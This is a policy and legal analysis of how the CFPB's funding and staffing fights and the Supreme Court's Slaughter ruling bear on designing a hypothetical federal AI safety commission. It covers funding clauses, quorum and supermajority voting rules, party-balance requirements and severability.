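The filing also weakened the financial case for layoffs. Vought had told the D.C. Circuit that, because Congress lowered the bureau's funding cap in 2025, the bureau would run out of money in the last quarter of 2026 if it kept its staff. In a declaration attached to the *Joint Status Report and Motion for Partial Stay* (2026), the bureau's finance chief, Ngagne Gueye, said it could pay its current staff indefinitely, provided its spending grew no faster than a federal index of employers' labour costs. He credited savings by the bureau's leaders and the fact that it had not replaced employees who left.

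Those departures are the injunction's main weakness. By spring 2026 the bureau had lost almost a third of its staff without any mass layoff. In May it announced that it would reassign everyone to Washington, which was likely to drive resignations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026). Banking Dive reported that the bureau would treat employees who missed the deadline to respond as having refused. The July agreement covers only the layoff plan, so the union would have to challenge the reassignments separately.

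### An opinion that there was no money to ask for

Vought said in October 2025 that he was working to "close down the agency" and would succeed within a few months. By then the bureau was using up its reserves. On 7 November the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office whose legal opinions executive agencies treat as binding, issued an opinion he had requested on whether the bureau could still draw money from the Federal Reserve.

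The bureau may draw its funding from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". OLC concluded that this term means profit, calculated as revenue minus interest expenses. The Federal Reserve earns interest on the bonds it holds and pays interest on the money that banks keep with it. After it raised interest rates in 2022, the interest it paid began to exceed its income. On OLC's reading, it then had nothing to transfer to the bureau, and would have nothing in any later period when it ran a loss.

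The Federal Reserve can still pay its bills when it runs a loss. It normally sends its surplus to the Treasury. When its costs exceed its income, it stops those payments, records the shortfall as a "deferred asset", and reduces that balance with later income. In November 2025 the deferred asset stood at about $243.8 billion. The Federal Reserve had kept funding the CFPB while these losses accumulated.

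Vought announced on 10 November that he would not ask the Federal Reserve for more money. Instead, he invoked a clause meant for years when the bureau's needs exceed the cap, and reported to the president and the appropriations committees that it needed a new appropriation. His lawyers told the court that they did not know whether Congress would provide one. The bureau would have depended on an appropriations vote, which its funding law was written to avoid. The administration expected the money to run out in early 2026 and announced plans to hand the bureau's enforcement cases to the Justice Department, according to America's Credit Unions' *Court rules against administration's attempt to withhold CFPB funding*.

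The union asked Jackson whether her injunction allowed this. On 30 December 2025 she ruled that the bureau had to keep requesting enough money to carry out its legal duties. She rejected OLC's reading as contrary to the statute's text and purpose, and noted that it broke sharply with the bureau's practice of requesting funds even when the Federal Reserve was losing money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Admin Must Seek CFPB Funds From Fed, Judge Rules* (2025). She wrote that following it "would be tantamount to closing what is left of the Bureau" (quoted by New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025). On 9 January 2026 Vought requested $145 million for January to March and recorded his disagreement. The bureau did not appeal Jackson's ruling, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds* (2026).

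Three nonprofits, led by Rise Economy, also sued, filing in California on 5 December 2025. Twenty-one states and the District of Columbia followed on 22 December, in a case that the Oregon Department of Justice's *Defunding the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* tracks. After the $145 million arrived, the government argued that both cases were moot, meaning a judge had nothing left to decide. It also told the California court that the Federal Reserve seemed to be profitable again, because its deferred asset had fallen from $243.818 billion to $243.700 billion.

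Judge Edward Davila, who heard the California case, was not persuaded. The government still defended OLC's reading and would follow it the next time it judged that the Federal Reserve was losing money. The bureau draws its funding quarterly, and three months is too short to resolve a lawsuit, so plaintiffs might have had to start again each time.

### What "combined earnings" means

The best argument for OLC's reading starts with the word "earnings", which dictionaries and accountants often use for what is left after costs. Congress wrote "revenues" elsewhere in the 2010 law, which suggests that it meant something different here. The drafting history also gives OLC some support. The House bill would have had the Federal Reserve transfer a fixed 10 percent of its expenses and did not mention earnings, but Congress chose the Senate's text, which names earnings as the source. In a normal year,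 each dollar the bureau receives is a dollar the Treasury does not, so it is plausible that Congress meant the bureau to share in a surplus and did not consider years without one.

On 13 March 2026, Davila ruled for the nonprofits. He pointed out that the same dictionaries also define earnings as something earned, such as wages, with nothing deducted. He found the law's use of "revenues" inconclusive because other sections use "earnings" for income from investments. He read the rejection of the House bill as a choice to fund the bureau according to its needs instead of by a fixed percentage. He also thought business usage was a poor guide to a central bank, which does not exist to make a profit and can keep operating at a loss.

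The weakest part of OLC's argument is its formula, which subtracts interest but not the Federal Reserve's other expenses. The result is not profit in any ordinary sense, and the Federal Reserve does not publish it. The law on the Federal Reserve's surplus uses "net earnings" for money left after expenses and dividends, while the CFPB's law omits the word "net". The bureau had told a court in 2024 that the phrase in its law meant the Federal Reserve System's income. Jerome Powell, then the Federal Reserve's chair, testified in February 2025 that the Federal Reserve had studied the question carefully and was still required to pay.

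Davila also reasoned that, under OLC's reading, the bureau would lose its funding whenever the Federal Reserve was losing money, probably including times of economic upheaval, when consumers would need the bureau most. OLC's reading is defensible if one looks only at the word "earnings", but it fits badly with nearly everything else in the statute and with fourteen years of practice.

He also rejected two arguments that would have mattered even if OLC were right about profit. The statute orders the Federal Reserve to transfer the amount "determined by the Director" but does not expressly tell the director to send a letter, so OLC inferred that the director need not communicate the amount. The government added that the Federal Reserve had never asked for it. Davila agreed that the text left a gap, but held that a director's duty to keep the bureau running includes asking for its money, as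 every earlier director had done. He also found nothing in the law that let the head of the CFPB decide how much the Federal Reserve had earned.

The government appealed on 11 May 2026. On 28 September a third federal judge ruled the attempt to halt the bureau's funding unlawful and unconstitutional (Berry 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*).

Davila's order requires the bureau to keep requesting funds, but it leaves the amount to the director's judgment of what is reasonably necessary. This matters to a drafter because a director could request very little without relying on OLC's theory, by finding that very little was necessary. Only Jackson's temporary injunction ties the request to what the bureau needs to perform its duties.

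### Drafting against a shutdown from within

Automatic transfers would have made Vought's refusals to request money, in the $0 letter of February 2025 and the announcement that November, irrelevant. For the example commission, the clause could read: "On the first day of each quarter the Secretary of the Treasury shall transfer $50 million to the Commission. No request is required." The House's version of the CFPB law would have worked much like this. The transfer should not shrink when the commission has money in reserve. A reserve protects the commission if a large developer stops paying the levy, but the CFPB's reserve gave Vought his reason for requesting nothing.

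The president can also dismiss the Treasury Secretary, who might withhold the money. But the statute would name a date and a sum, so the violation would be obvious, and a judge could enforce the requirement without deciding what the commission needs. The larger weakness is that an agency can receive money and not spend it. Vought had hundreds of millions of dollars in reserve when, according to the union, he told the staff to stop work.

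If the 2010 law had defined combined earnings as "all income, before deducting any expense", OLC could not have reinterpreted the phrase in its opinion of November 2025. An AI levy needs an equally clear definition, because a developer can take in billions of dollars and still report a loss. If the levy were on "earnings", the developer could argue that it owes nothing. The statute should therefore use "revenue", define it as gross receipts, and name the official who calculates it. It should also require the Treasury to make up any shortfall.

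However, no drafter can define every term, and lawyers looking for a way to stop the funding need only one loose one. If the 2010 law had defined "earnings", OLC might have turned to "reasonably necessary". A second safeguard would be a clause requiring transfers to continue at the previous quarter's level until a court has ruled on any dispute about the statute's meaning. The agency would then keep receiving money during a lawsuit, and the delay would burden those trying to stop the transfers.

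A spending floor addresses a head who receives the money but does not spend it. It would have applied to the stop-work orders and cancelled contracts of February 2025, and would fill the gap in Davila's order. A cap alone would let the executive spend less, so the example commission's statute should require it to spend "not less than" 85 percent of its yearly amount, or $170 million. The floor should also apply each quarter, because a yearly floor would let a hostile majority do nothing for months before it broke the law.

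A hostile majority could meet the spending floor by paying for office leases and consultants. Separate minimums for testing, reviews and the incident database would make that harder, but they would also make it harder for a well-run commission to adjust when its costs change. Expressing the floor as a percentage keeps it workable if Congress cuts the budget, as it cut the CFPB's cap in 2025.

Judge Jackson could block the plan to lay off 90 percent of the staff because the 2010 law required the bureau to perform specific tasks, and about 170 people could not have done them all. But the law set no minimum staff level, so the bureau could return with a plan for 556 people and argue that this was enough. If the law had set a minimum of 1,200, for instance, the revised plan would have been plainly illegal.

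If the example commission expects to employ 500 people, its statute could require at least 400, including 150 who test models. The minimum has to count people actually at work, since the CFPB lost a third of its staff while an injunction protected them from mass layoffs. If staffing fell below the minimum, the commission should have to start hiring within a fixed time and be barred from moving offices until staffing recovered. Even so, a head could hire slowly or hire people who cannot do the work. A president might also claim that a staffing minimum interferes with his control of the executive branch, but *Slaughter* concerned his power to dismiss agency leaders, and Congress has always decided which offices exist.

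The duties should be specific enough for a judge to enforce. The commission could meet a duty to "oversee frontier models" with a token effort, so the statute should instead require something like publishing test results for each model within 90 days of submission. The statute must also specify what happens if the commission does nothing. If silence counts as approval, a president can end pre-release review by emptying the office. If developers need approval to release a model, a shutdown would block every new frontier model, which would give developers a strong reason to defend the commission. A president could respond by having his commissioners approve everything, so approval should be valid only if the commission has published the test results.

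All of these clauses work only if someone can enforce them in court. The D.C. Circuit panel of August 2025 ruled against the union largely because it thought the plaintiffs had brought the wrong kind of case. Fortune (2025) described the question before the full court as whether the union could sue over the layoffs at all. A clause giving named parties the right to sue could have avoided much of that dispute. Such a clause should let the employees' union go straight to a federal court when a layoff would breach the staffing minimum. It should also state that a failure to transfer, spend or hire counts as a final decision that courts can review, since the government argued in California that Vought's refusal was not one.

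Congress cannot give this right to everyone, because the Constitution requires a plaintiff to have suffered, or to face, a real injury. The nonprofits in the California case met that test because the law entitles the public to certain mortgage lending data and to reports on consumer complaints, and they used both in their work. One of them, the Woodstock Institute, runs a data portal built on the mortgage data. If the example commission had to publish its incident database every month, the researchers, insurers and state agencies that relied on it would have a similar claim when publication stopped.

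A plaintiff who wins gets only what the statute requires. If the statute requires the commission to keep 150 testers and publish results within 90 days, a judge can order it to do so, but would find it very hard to tell whether the testers looked seriously for dangerous capabilities or ran the easiest tests.

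## Limiting White House control by means other than job protection

Congress can no longer protect most commissioners from being fired for refusing a president's instructions. It can still decide how many members must agree before a regulator acts, what the regulator must publish and by when, and who can sue it. These rules limit a president who wants the regulator to act much more effectively than one who wants it to do nothing.

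### Direction without dismissal

President Trump's Executive Order 14215 of 18 February 2025 gave the White House broad influence over independent agencies. Its best-known provision requires White House review of their rules, but *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, also covers their spending and planning. Where the law allows, OMB's director may adjust an agency's instalments of money to forbid spending on a particular activity. Agency chairs must consult regularly with OMB and with the White House's domestic policy and economic councils, and must send OMB their strategic plans for clearance. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its supervision of banks.

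The clause on legal interpretation may matter most. It binds every executive branch employee to the president's and the attorney general's opinions on questions of law, and nobody may advance a different reading in a regulation, guidance or court filing without permission. Suppose the example commission may withdraw a model that poses a "serious risk to public safety", and the attorney general decides that a risk is serious only once someone has been hurt. The commission's engineers could still report that a model helps people make nerve agents, but its lawyers could not argue that the report justifies a withdrawal. Judges could disagree with the attorney general, since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of statutes, but they would not reach the question unless the commission issued an order.

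The order applies only as far as the law allows, so Congress can override much of it by statute. If the statute defined "serious risk" precisely, the attorney general would have little left to interpret. A statutory exemption from White House review would remove only the duty to submit rules. The president could still ask to see a draft and, since *Slaughter*, could fire a commissioner who refused.

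A president can also exert control over an agency by naming acting officials, such as Russell Vought at the CFPB. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act does not cover seats on a multimember commission, but it would cover the head of the example commission's testing laboratory if Congress required presidential appointment and Senate confirmation for that post. Requiring confirmation, though it looks like a check on the president, would then let the president choose a temporary head, generally for up to 210 days and longer while a nomination is pending. The act would not apply if the commission appointed the laboratory head itself.

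The president also usually chooses a commission's chair from among its members. Under the 1914 law, the FTC's members elected their own chair, and Congress could return to that arrangement. A president could still dismiss a chair but could not pick the next one.

The president can also leave seats empty. In March 2025, the White House press secretary answered "No" when asked whether Trump would appoint Democrats to independent commissions (The Washington Times, 2025). Of 33 full-time boards and commissions, 23 have some rule on party balance. The Partnership for Public Service's *Dismantling Independence* found that nearly 40 percent of the bodies with such rules had no Democrats left.

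Some commissions cannot act without a minimum number of members. Trump's dismissal of Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025 left the National Labor Relations Board with two members, one fewer than it needs to decide cases. Bednar and Phillips (2025), two professors who filed a brief in *Slaughter*, warned that the president's position would let him disable or restructure commissions at will.

### The FTC after *Slaughter*

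On 1 July 2026, two days after *Slaughter*, the FTC's two remaining members, both Republicans, voted 2–0 to propose a policy statement on AI that Trump had ordered the previous December. His order gave the commission 90 days, according to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026), so the proposal was at least three months late. In the FTC's announcement (2026), Chairman Andrew Ferguson said he wanted a final policy that "advances President Donald Trump's goal" of American dominance in AI.

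The FTC relies on Section 5 of its founding act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the FTC's reasoning that AI companies have led users to expect systems that try to answer accurately, so a company deceives users if it secretly steers answers toward some other aim, such as an ideological one. If a state law requires such steering, it conflicts with Section 5, which preempts (overrides) it. The FTC's main example is Colorado's AI law, which may make developers liable when their customers' use of a product has discriminatory results. A developer might adjust its model's output to lower that risk, and the FTC says that complying with state law would be no defence if the developer did not tell users.

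The FTC accepts disclosure, which weakens the preemption argument. A developer that prominently tells users what it has adjusted, and why, can obey both Colorado and the FTC, so in most cases the two do not directly conflict. Arnold & Porter notes a fallback argument that such state laws make hidden steering more likely and so obstruct the federal law's purpose.

Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, objects that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law, and that the Supreme Court has denied agencies any special authority to decide preemption questions unless Congress grants it. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw its proposal, arguing in part that the agency cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has left alone. The attorneys general of 19 other states and the District of Columbia joined the Massachusetts Attorney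 General (2026) in a comment on the proposal.

A court would probably reject the theory for most state laws. But a policy statement can influence companies without a court's backing, because a developer may change its product to avoid an FTC investigation.

Trump gave the instruction six months before the *Slaughter* ruling, when the only commissioners left were from his own party. That makes it hard to show that the proposal was one of the ruling's first visible results, as Branch treats it. The episode is better evidence of what a commission does once its opposing members have gone. The ruling now lets presidents keep a commission in that state for as long as they like.

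The FTC also set aside its earlier order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, after concluding that the order unduly burdened AI innovation and so conflicted with the administration's AI policy, according to JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards*. The FTC's rules allow it to reopen a final order whenever the public interest or changed conditions warrant it. If the example commission had the same rule, a withdrawal order would last only as long as a majority of commissioners wanted it to.

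### Quorums and supermajorities

Two members could propose the AI statement because the FTC's statute sets no quorum, and under the commission's own rules a majority of the members in office is enough. If the law had required three, Ferguson would have had to wait for the Senate to confirm another member. Some commissions, such as the National Transportation Safety Board, have a statutory quorum, but many do not, according to the Congressional Research Service. A statutory quorum gives the Senate some control, because the Senate can stop a commission from acting by refusing to confirm nominees.

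A quorum rule can disable a commission that Congress wants to keep working. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases with only two members, after two members had decided almost 600 of them. A president who wants less regulation can now disable a commission by dismissing members until too few remain for a quorum.

For the example commission, a sensible compromise is to require three members for rules, penalties, approvals and withdrawal orders, and no quorum for testing or the incident database. The statute should give those two jobs to the staff directly, because courts have disagreed about whether staff can keep using delegated powers after a commission loses its quorum.

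On most commissions the president's party holds a bare majority of seats, so a supermajority voting rule forces it to win over at least one member from the other side. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), for example, has six seats, with at most three for either party, and needs four votes for its most important decisions, so it cannot make them when its members split evenly.

Supermajority rules seem fairly likely to survive a court challenge. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned the general procedural rules that Congress sets for agencies, though a voting rule for a single commission is less general. The president can also dismiss any member who votes no, which makes it harder to argue that the rule takes away his power. But supermajority rules slow a commission down and sometimes prevent it from acting at all.

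### Choosing who sits on the commission

A supermajority rule restrains the president only if some member is willing to disagree with him. Congress wrote party-balance rules to make such disagreement likely. But the FTC's cap of three members from one party does not require the president to appoint anyone from the other. He can also nominate an independent who shares his views, or a friendly member of the opposing party.

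The FEC's statute does not limit dismissal, but by custom presidents did not dismiss members from the other party. Trump was the first to do so, when he removed Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat who had served for 23 years, according to Executive Functions' *The Federal Election Commission After Slaughter*. She called the dismissal illegal but did not challenge it in court.

*Slaughter* did not decide whether Congress may still limit how many of a commission's seats one party can hold. Before the ruling, a post on Notice & Comment predicted that the Supreme Court would let a president ignore the SEC's limit. A later post there argues that the decision exposes party-balance, qualification and quorum rules to challenge. The strongest support for such challenges is Roberts's statement that neither Congress nor the courts may "saddle" a president with people he cannot work with.

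But Roberts was writing about dismissals, and a party cap only narrows the choice of nominees. *Myers*, the 1926 decision that Roberts relied on throughout, accepted that Congress may set qualifications for an office as long as it does not in effect choose the person. A requirement of technical experience fits that rule well. A party cap is more likely to be struck down, because party membership has little to do with whether someone can do the job.

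Qualification requirements can make seats hard to fill in this field. Congress could require three of the example commission's members to have led technical work on AI or computer security, and bar anyone who had worked for a frontier developer in the past two years. Because so much of the expertise is inside those companies, the two rules together might leave very few candidates, and a president who wanted the seats empty could use the shortage as an excuse.

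Senate confirmation is the most legally secure of these checks because it comes from the Constitution. It influences whom the president nominates, and a Senate of the other party can insist on commitments during the hearings. But confirmation does not protect the regulator's members from being fired if they keep those commitments against the president's wishes. It can also take many months, and the Senate cannot confirm anyone the president has not nominated.

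Staggered terms no longer constrain a new president, but they still keep several terms from expiring at once and leaving the agency without a quorum. Congress can add a holdover clause, which lets members stay after their terms expire until a successor arrives. This keeps seats filled, but it lets a president keep a compliant member for years without another Senate confirmation. Weintraub spent 18 of her 23 years at the FEC as a holdover. Limiting holdovers to one year would give the Senate time to act without letting members stay indefinitely.

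### Reasons, deadlines, reports and courts

Congress can also require the commission to publish its test results, its reasons and any dissent before a decision takes effect. Publication helps because courts can overturn a decision when the agency has ignored the evidence or failed to explain itself. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court blocked the addition of a citizenship question to the census because the official reason for it appeared contrived. A requirement to log every White House contact about a particular model would give judges similar evidence, though a president might resist it as an intrusion on confidential advice.

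Publication also carries a risk that is unusual for a regulator, because a full account of how a model helped testers design a pathogen would help anyone who wanted to repeat it. The statute should let the commission put such details in a confidential annex for the courts and designated members of Congress. A commission under political pressure could hide embarrassing results there, so each public summary should at least state which tests the model failed.

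Executive Order 14215 makes the attorney general's opinions binding on questions of law, but what a test found is a question of fact. The more a regulator's decision depends on published measurements, the less the White House can change it by reinterpreting the statute.

Congress can limit delay by setting deadlines in the statute. The Administrative Procedure Act lets a court compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". If the statute sets a date, a judge does not have to decide how much delay is unreasonable. A date also limits White House review, which can normally take up to 90 days for a rule. But a judge can only order the commission to make a decision, without dictating the outcome. A short deadline may also force a decision on a new kind of model before the testers understand it. Allowing one 30-day extension, with published reasons, would ease that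 problem without permitting indefinite delay.

Reports to Congress take little effort and are easy to ignore. They are most useful when the head of the testing laboratory sends them directly to the committees, because OMB otherwise reviews what agencies tell Congress. If the White House told the laboratory to stop testing for cyberattack skills, the committees would learn of it from a direct report and could hold hearings or put pressure on nominees. Their strongest response would be to attach conditions to the commission's funding, which would be harder if the money came from a levy outside annual appropriations.

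Judicial review normally helps those who want less regulation. A developer can challenge a withdrawal order, but under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) courts generally will not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. They can review it if Congress has told the agency when it must act. The example commission's statute should therefore say that it "shall" act when a model fails a listed test, and name who can sue if it does not. That will bring more lawsuits, including weak ones, and a model may be off the market before a court decides the case.

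### Gorsuch's warning about broad powers

Justice Gorsuch joined the majority in *Slaughter* but wrote separately about what the decision left in place. He writes that early twentieth-century scholars such as Woodrow Wilson wanted neutral experts to govern complex industries free from politics, but Congress never got such experts. William Humphrey, for example, seems to have owed his FTC seat to party loyalty and perhaps to his ties with the lumber industry. In Gorsuch's account, once the Court upheld Humphrey's job protection in 1935, giving agencies sweeping powers became more attractive because presidents could not easily use those powers themselves.

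*Slaughter* ended removal protection but left the agencies' powers in place. Agencies can still write rules that carry criminal penalties and judge cases in-house, but they now do so under White House control. Gorsuch also worried that a president could use several agencies against the same company. A company out of favour might survive an investigation by one agency, only to face a hostile rule from a second and prosecution for breaking the rules of a third.

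Congress may be unable to take those powers back over a veto. If every member votes, a delegation of power can pass the House with 218 votes, but overriding a veto takes 290 there and 67 in the Senate. Gorsuch called this a "ratchet effect".

The concurrence's central historical claim, that Congress would have delegated less power without the promise of independence, is plausible but unproven. Gorsuch answered "maybe" when he asked whether Congress would have delegated as much anyway, since it also gave broad powers to agencies whose heads presidents could always dismiss. The evidence is strongest for the FTC, because a 1941 study quoted in Slaughter's brief found that nobody had proposed creating the commission unless it was independent.

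Gorsuch wanted the courts to intervene, chiefly by enforcing limits on how much lawmaking power Congress can hand over and by requiring clear authorization for extraordinary powers. Epstein Becker Green's *What the Most Important Separate Opinion of the October 2025 Term Means* interprets his concurrence as a roadmap for litigants. However, no other justice joined it, and in the 2025 telecommunications levy case only three justices, including Gorsuch, found that Congress had handed over too much power.

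The warning is useful for a new AI regulator whatever the courts do. Congress now knows that the president will control the commission, so it can write each power as if for a president it distrusts. Suppose the statute let the example commission withdraw any model that poses an "unreasonable risk". A president could direct his commissioners to find such a risk in a model whose political answers he disliked. The FTC has already proposed treating some ideological steering as deception, under a statute that does not mention AI. That abuse would be much harder if the statute allowed withdrawal only when tests show that a model gives an untrained person substantial help in building a weapon of mass destruction, or meets another listed condition. Congress should also specify in the statute which state rules it displaces, and give the commission no say in the matter.

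A list of dangers written into law today will miss those that nobody has yet noticed. Congress has still not passed a comprehensive AI law, so it is unlikely to update the list every year. Branch points out that the open wording of Section 5 of the FTC Act let the FTC respond to new technologies without waiting for Congress. Tests for the listed dangers go out of date even faster than the list itself.

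Congress could fix the harms and the consequences in the statute, and let the commission choose and update the tests that measure those harms. The commission could also add a new harm to the list for 18 months, after which the addition would lapse unless Congress passed a law to keep it. Because additions would lapse by default, a president could not keep the extra power by vetoing a repeal. However, developers could end a useful addition by persuading one chamber to do nothing. That risk is too great for the core list, which should be permanent, but it is worth taking for additions made by commissioners whom a president controls.

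### A four-of-five vote for withdrawal orders

Suppose the example commission needs four votes out of five to order a model's withdrawal. Three members belong to the president's party and two to the other.

Suppose a president wants to punish a developer that has criticised him, although the testers have found nothing wrong with its model. The three members loyal to him could not pass an order on their own, even if he dismissed the two who object. He would need at least one new member, whom the Senate would have to confirm and who could not come from his own party if the party cap holds. An order that the three could otherwise have issued in a day would take months, giving the developer time to make its case in public.

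The president might still go around the commission by acting through the Commerce Department, which forced withdrawals in June 2026 without needing any commission's vote. To prevent this, Congress would have to make a commission order the only way for the government to withdraw a model on safety grounds. That would also remove a way to respond quickly in an emergency, so a narrow exception could let the Commerce Department suspend a model for 14 days while the commission decides.

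Suppose instead that the developer is the president's friend, and three members want its model withdrawn. Under a simple majority rule, he would have to dismiss one of them before the vote to block the order, but under the four-vote rule it would fail without his doing anything. If four members want the withdrawal, he can block it by dismissing one, and if all five do, by dismissing two. He can then leave the seats empty, because only he can nominate replacements.

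One response is to count the votes as a share of the members in office. The table compares this with a fixed four votes.

| Members in office | Votes needed if the rule is always four | Votes needed if the rule is four-fifths of those in office |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | No order possible | 3 |
| 2 | No order possible | 2 |
| 1 | No order possible | 1 |

The share rule keeps the commission working but gives up the protection against punishment. A president could dismiss everyone except two allies, who could then withdraw any model they liked by a 2–0 vote, the margin by which the FTC issued its AI proposal. The fixed number is safer, and lifting a withdrawal order should also take four votes. Otherwise a later majority could cancel the order, as the FTC did with its order against Rytr.

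A president could still protect a favoured developer, and Congress can deal with that better by changing what happens when the commission does nothing. Approval to sell a model could lapse after 12 months unless three members voted to renew it after publishing new test results. A president who emptied the commission would then let the favoured developer's approval run out. The serious drawback is that every other developer's approval would run out too, which would harm businesses that relied on those models and had no part in the dispute. A president who disliked the whole industry could shut it down by refusing to nominate anyone. Congress could reduce these harms by letting an approval continue for up to six months if the laboratory certified that the model had passed the latest tests. The laboratory's head would probably lose any claim to job protection by signing such certificates.

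## Preparing for a court ruling against part of the design

Courts would almost certainly strike down the job protection of the example commission's members. They might also reject a cap on members from one party, the laboratory head's protection or a penalty the commission imposes itself. The commission survives such a ruling only if the invalid part is severable, meaning that the rest of the statute stays in force without it. It then continues under members whom the president can dismiss. If the part is not severable, the commission loses its authority, and a developer can ignore its withdrawal order.

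### How the CFPB survived without its director's protection

In *Seila Law LLC v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), a law firm had refused to give the bureau documents, arguing that the director's protection from removal was unconstitutional. Five Supreme Court justices agreed, but that did not settle whether the firm had to hand over the documents. According to the Court, the firm could reject the demand outright if the bureau's powers were struck down along with the protection. If they were not, a lower court would still have to decide whether the demand was valid.

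Seven justices voted to cut out the removal protection and keep the bureau. They were Chief Justice Roberts, Justices Alito and Kavanaugh, and the four justices who would have upheld the protection. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch disagreed.

To decide whether the rest of a law survives, courts ask whether it can work on its own and whether Congress would have preferred no law at all to the one that remains. If the statute has a severability clause, judges presume that the rest survives unless there is strong evidence that Congress wanted otherwise. The 2010 law had such a clause. The firm dismissed it as boilerplate because it covered an 848-page act and appeared almost 600 pages before the removal provision. Roberts replied that drafters use boilerplate because it produces a predictable result.

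The firm's better argument was that Congress had wanted an independent bureau, and might not have freed it from yearly appropriations if it had known that the president would control it. Roberts accepted that Congress preferred an independent CFPB to a dependent one, but wrote that the only question for a court was whether Congress would have preferred a dependent CFPB to none. One of the agencies that had done the work before 2010 no longer existed. The others could not absorb an operation with 1,500 employees and a $500 million budget, and none could enforce the new ban on unfair and deceptive practices in consumer finance.

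That framing nearly always favours keeping the agency, because the court compares the weakened agency with no agency, not with what Congress would have built instead. Thomas objected that judges were guessing at hypothetical intentions. He wrote that early American courts had no severability doctrine and simply declined to enforce an unconstitutional statute in the case before them. He would have thrown out the CFPB's demand and stopped there, which would presumably have given the bureau's next target the same defence.

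A severability clause helps but is not essential. The 2002 law that created the audit board had none, yet in *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) the Court struck down only the limits on dismissing board members, by five votes to four. Roberts wrote that the rest of the law remained "fully operative", as quoted in the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court ‘Reinvigorates’ Separation of Powers with Ruling on SOX Board Removals*. Nothing showed that Congress would have preferred no board to one whose members the SEC could dismiss.

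*Slaughter* left open whether the FTC's removal protection can be severed from the rest of its statute. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that independence had been central to Congress's plans for such agencies. Roberts answered in footnote 3 of the Court's opinion that this mattered, if at all, only to severability. He cited the two earlier cases as the Court's usual practice and told the dissenters they could argue against it "in a case in which the severability question is before us". Five of the nine justices who decided *Slaughter*, including Sotomayor, had voted to sever in 2020, so a ruling that strips the FTC of its powers is possible but unlikely.

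### The labor board cases

Lower courts have already disagreed about a similar agency, the National Labor Relations Board. The president may dismiss its members only for neglect or malfeasance. The administrative law judges who hear its cases have two layers of protection, because the board must show good cause to the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose own members have for-cause protection. In August 2025 the Fifth Circuit upheld orders stopping the labor board's cases against SpaceX and two other companies, which had sued before their hearings began. The court found that this structure was probably unconstitutional, but thought it too early to decide whether severing the protections would be enough to fix the problem, according to the law firm Littler. Law360's *Aunt Bertha v. NLRB* reported that the labor board chose not to appeal.

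One of those companies, the social services platform Findhelp, won a permanent injunction from Judge Mark Pittman on 15 May 2026. He held that a court could not sever the protections because the defect came from the combined effect of several layers of protection in different statutes. The court would have to choose which layer to remove, which he considered legislating.

On 27 July another Texas judge, Amos Mazzant, reached the opposite result in a case brought by Aimbridge, a hotel management company. The labor board did not defend its members' protection from removal, and Mazzant struck it down, but he severed it from the rest of the statute and let the case against the company continue. According to Proskauer, he reasoned that the labor statute has a severability clause, that the Supreme Court had severed a nearly identical protection in *Seila Law*, and that the labor law had kept working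 after President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox. The last reason is weaker than it sounds, because her dismissal left the board without the quorum it needed to decide cases.

The remedy for the administrative law judges was harder to choose. Mazzant could remove the judges' own protection, or leave them with a single layer by removing the protection of the officials who review their dismissal. He chose the first, noting that the board's hearing examiners had no protection before Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act in 1946. Mazzant probably has the stronger argument, because the Supreme Court also severed in *Free Enterprise Fund*, where several provisions were unconstitutional only in combination. But Pittman was right that a judge who picks which layer to remove is choosing between designs. A drafter can avoid this by stating in the statute which layer should go first.

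Iafolla and Weykamp (2026) report in *NLRB Removal Protections Ruling Clouds Outlook for Halting Cases* that the Fifth Circuit had not resolved the disagreement by mid-August, and that attempts to halt labor board cases this way have mostly failed elsewhere. On 19 October the Supreme Court declined to hear Wilcox's case (Law360, *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter*). That case was about whether the president could dismiss her, so it would not have settled severability either.

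The next test may come in energy regulation. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate electricity and gas markets. The lawyer Harvey Reiter warns in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Slaughter Marked the End of Administrative Agencies’ Independence* that companies could use *Slaughter* to attack FERC's authority. He argues that Congress enacted protection from dismissal, staggered terms and party caps as a package, so a court might conclude that Congress would not have wanted the agency without its independence. He hopes the argument fails. American Efficient, a company that has sued to stop a FERC investigation, told a federal court in North Carolina in July that it was "evaluating next steps" after *Slaughter*.

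The argument ought to fail. Both energy acts have a severability clause, although Reiter writes that they lack one, and it is hard to believe that Congress would rather have left interstate power markets without a regulator. A new AI commission would be in a stronger position. In *Seila Law*, Roberts noted that Congress had passed the 2010 law knowing of constitutional objections to single directors. A Congress that protected AI commissioners from dismissal after *Slaughter* would know that the protection would almost certainly be struck down, and a judge could reasonably infer that it wanted the commission even without the protection.

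### Decisions the agency has already made

Severing the removal protection lets the agency keep operating but leaves the validity of its officials' earlier actions uncertain. Paul, Weiss notes that the Court did not address in *Slaughter* whether the ruling affects existing rules, enforcement decisions and consent decrees, and expects companies to challenge some of them.

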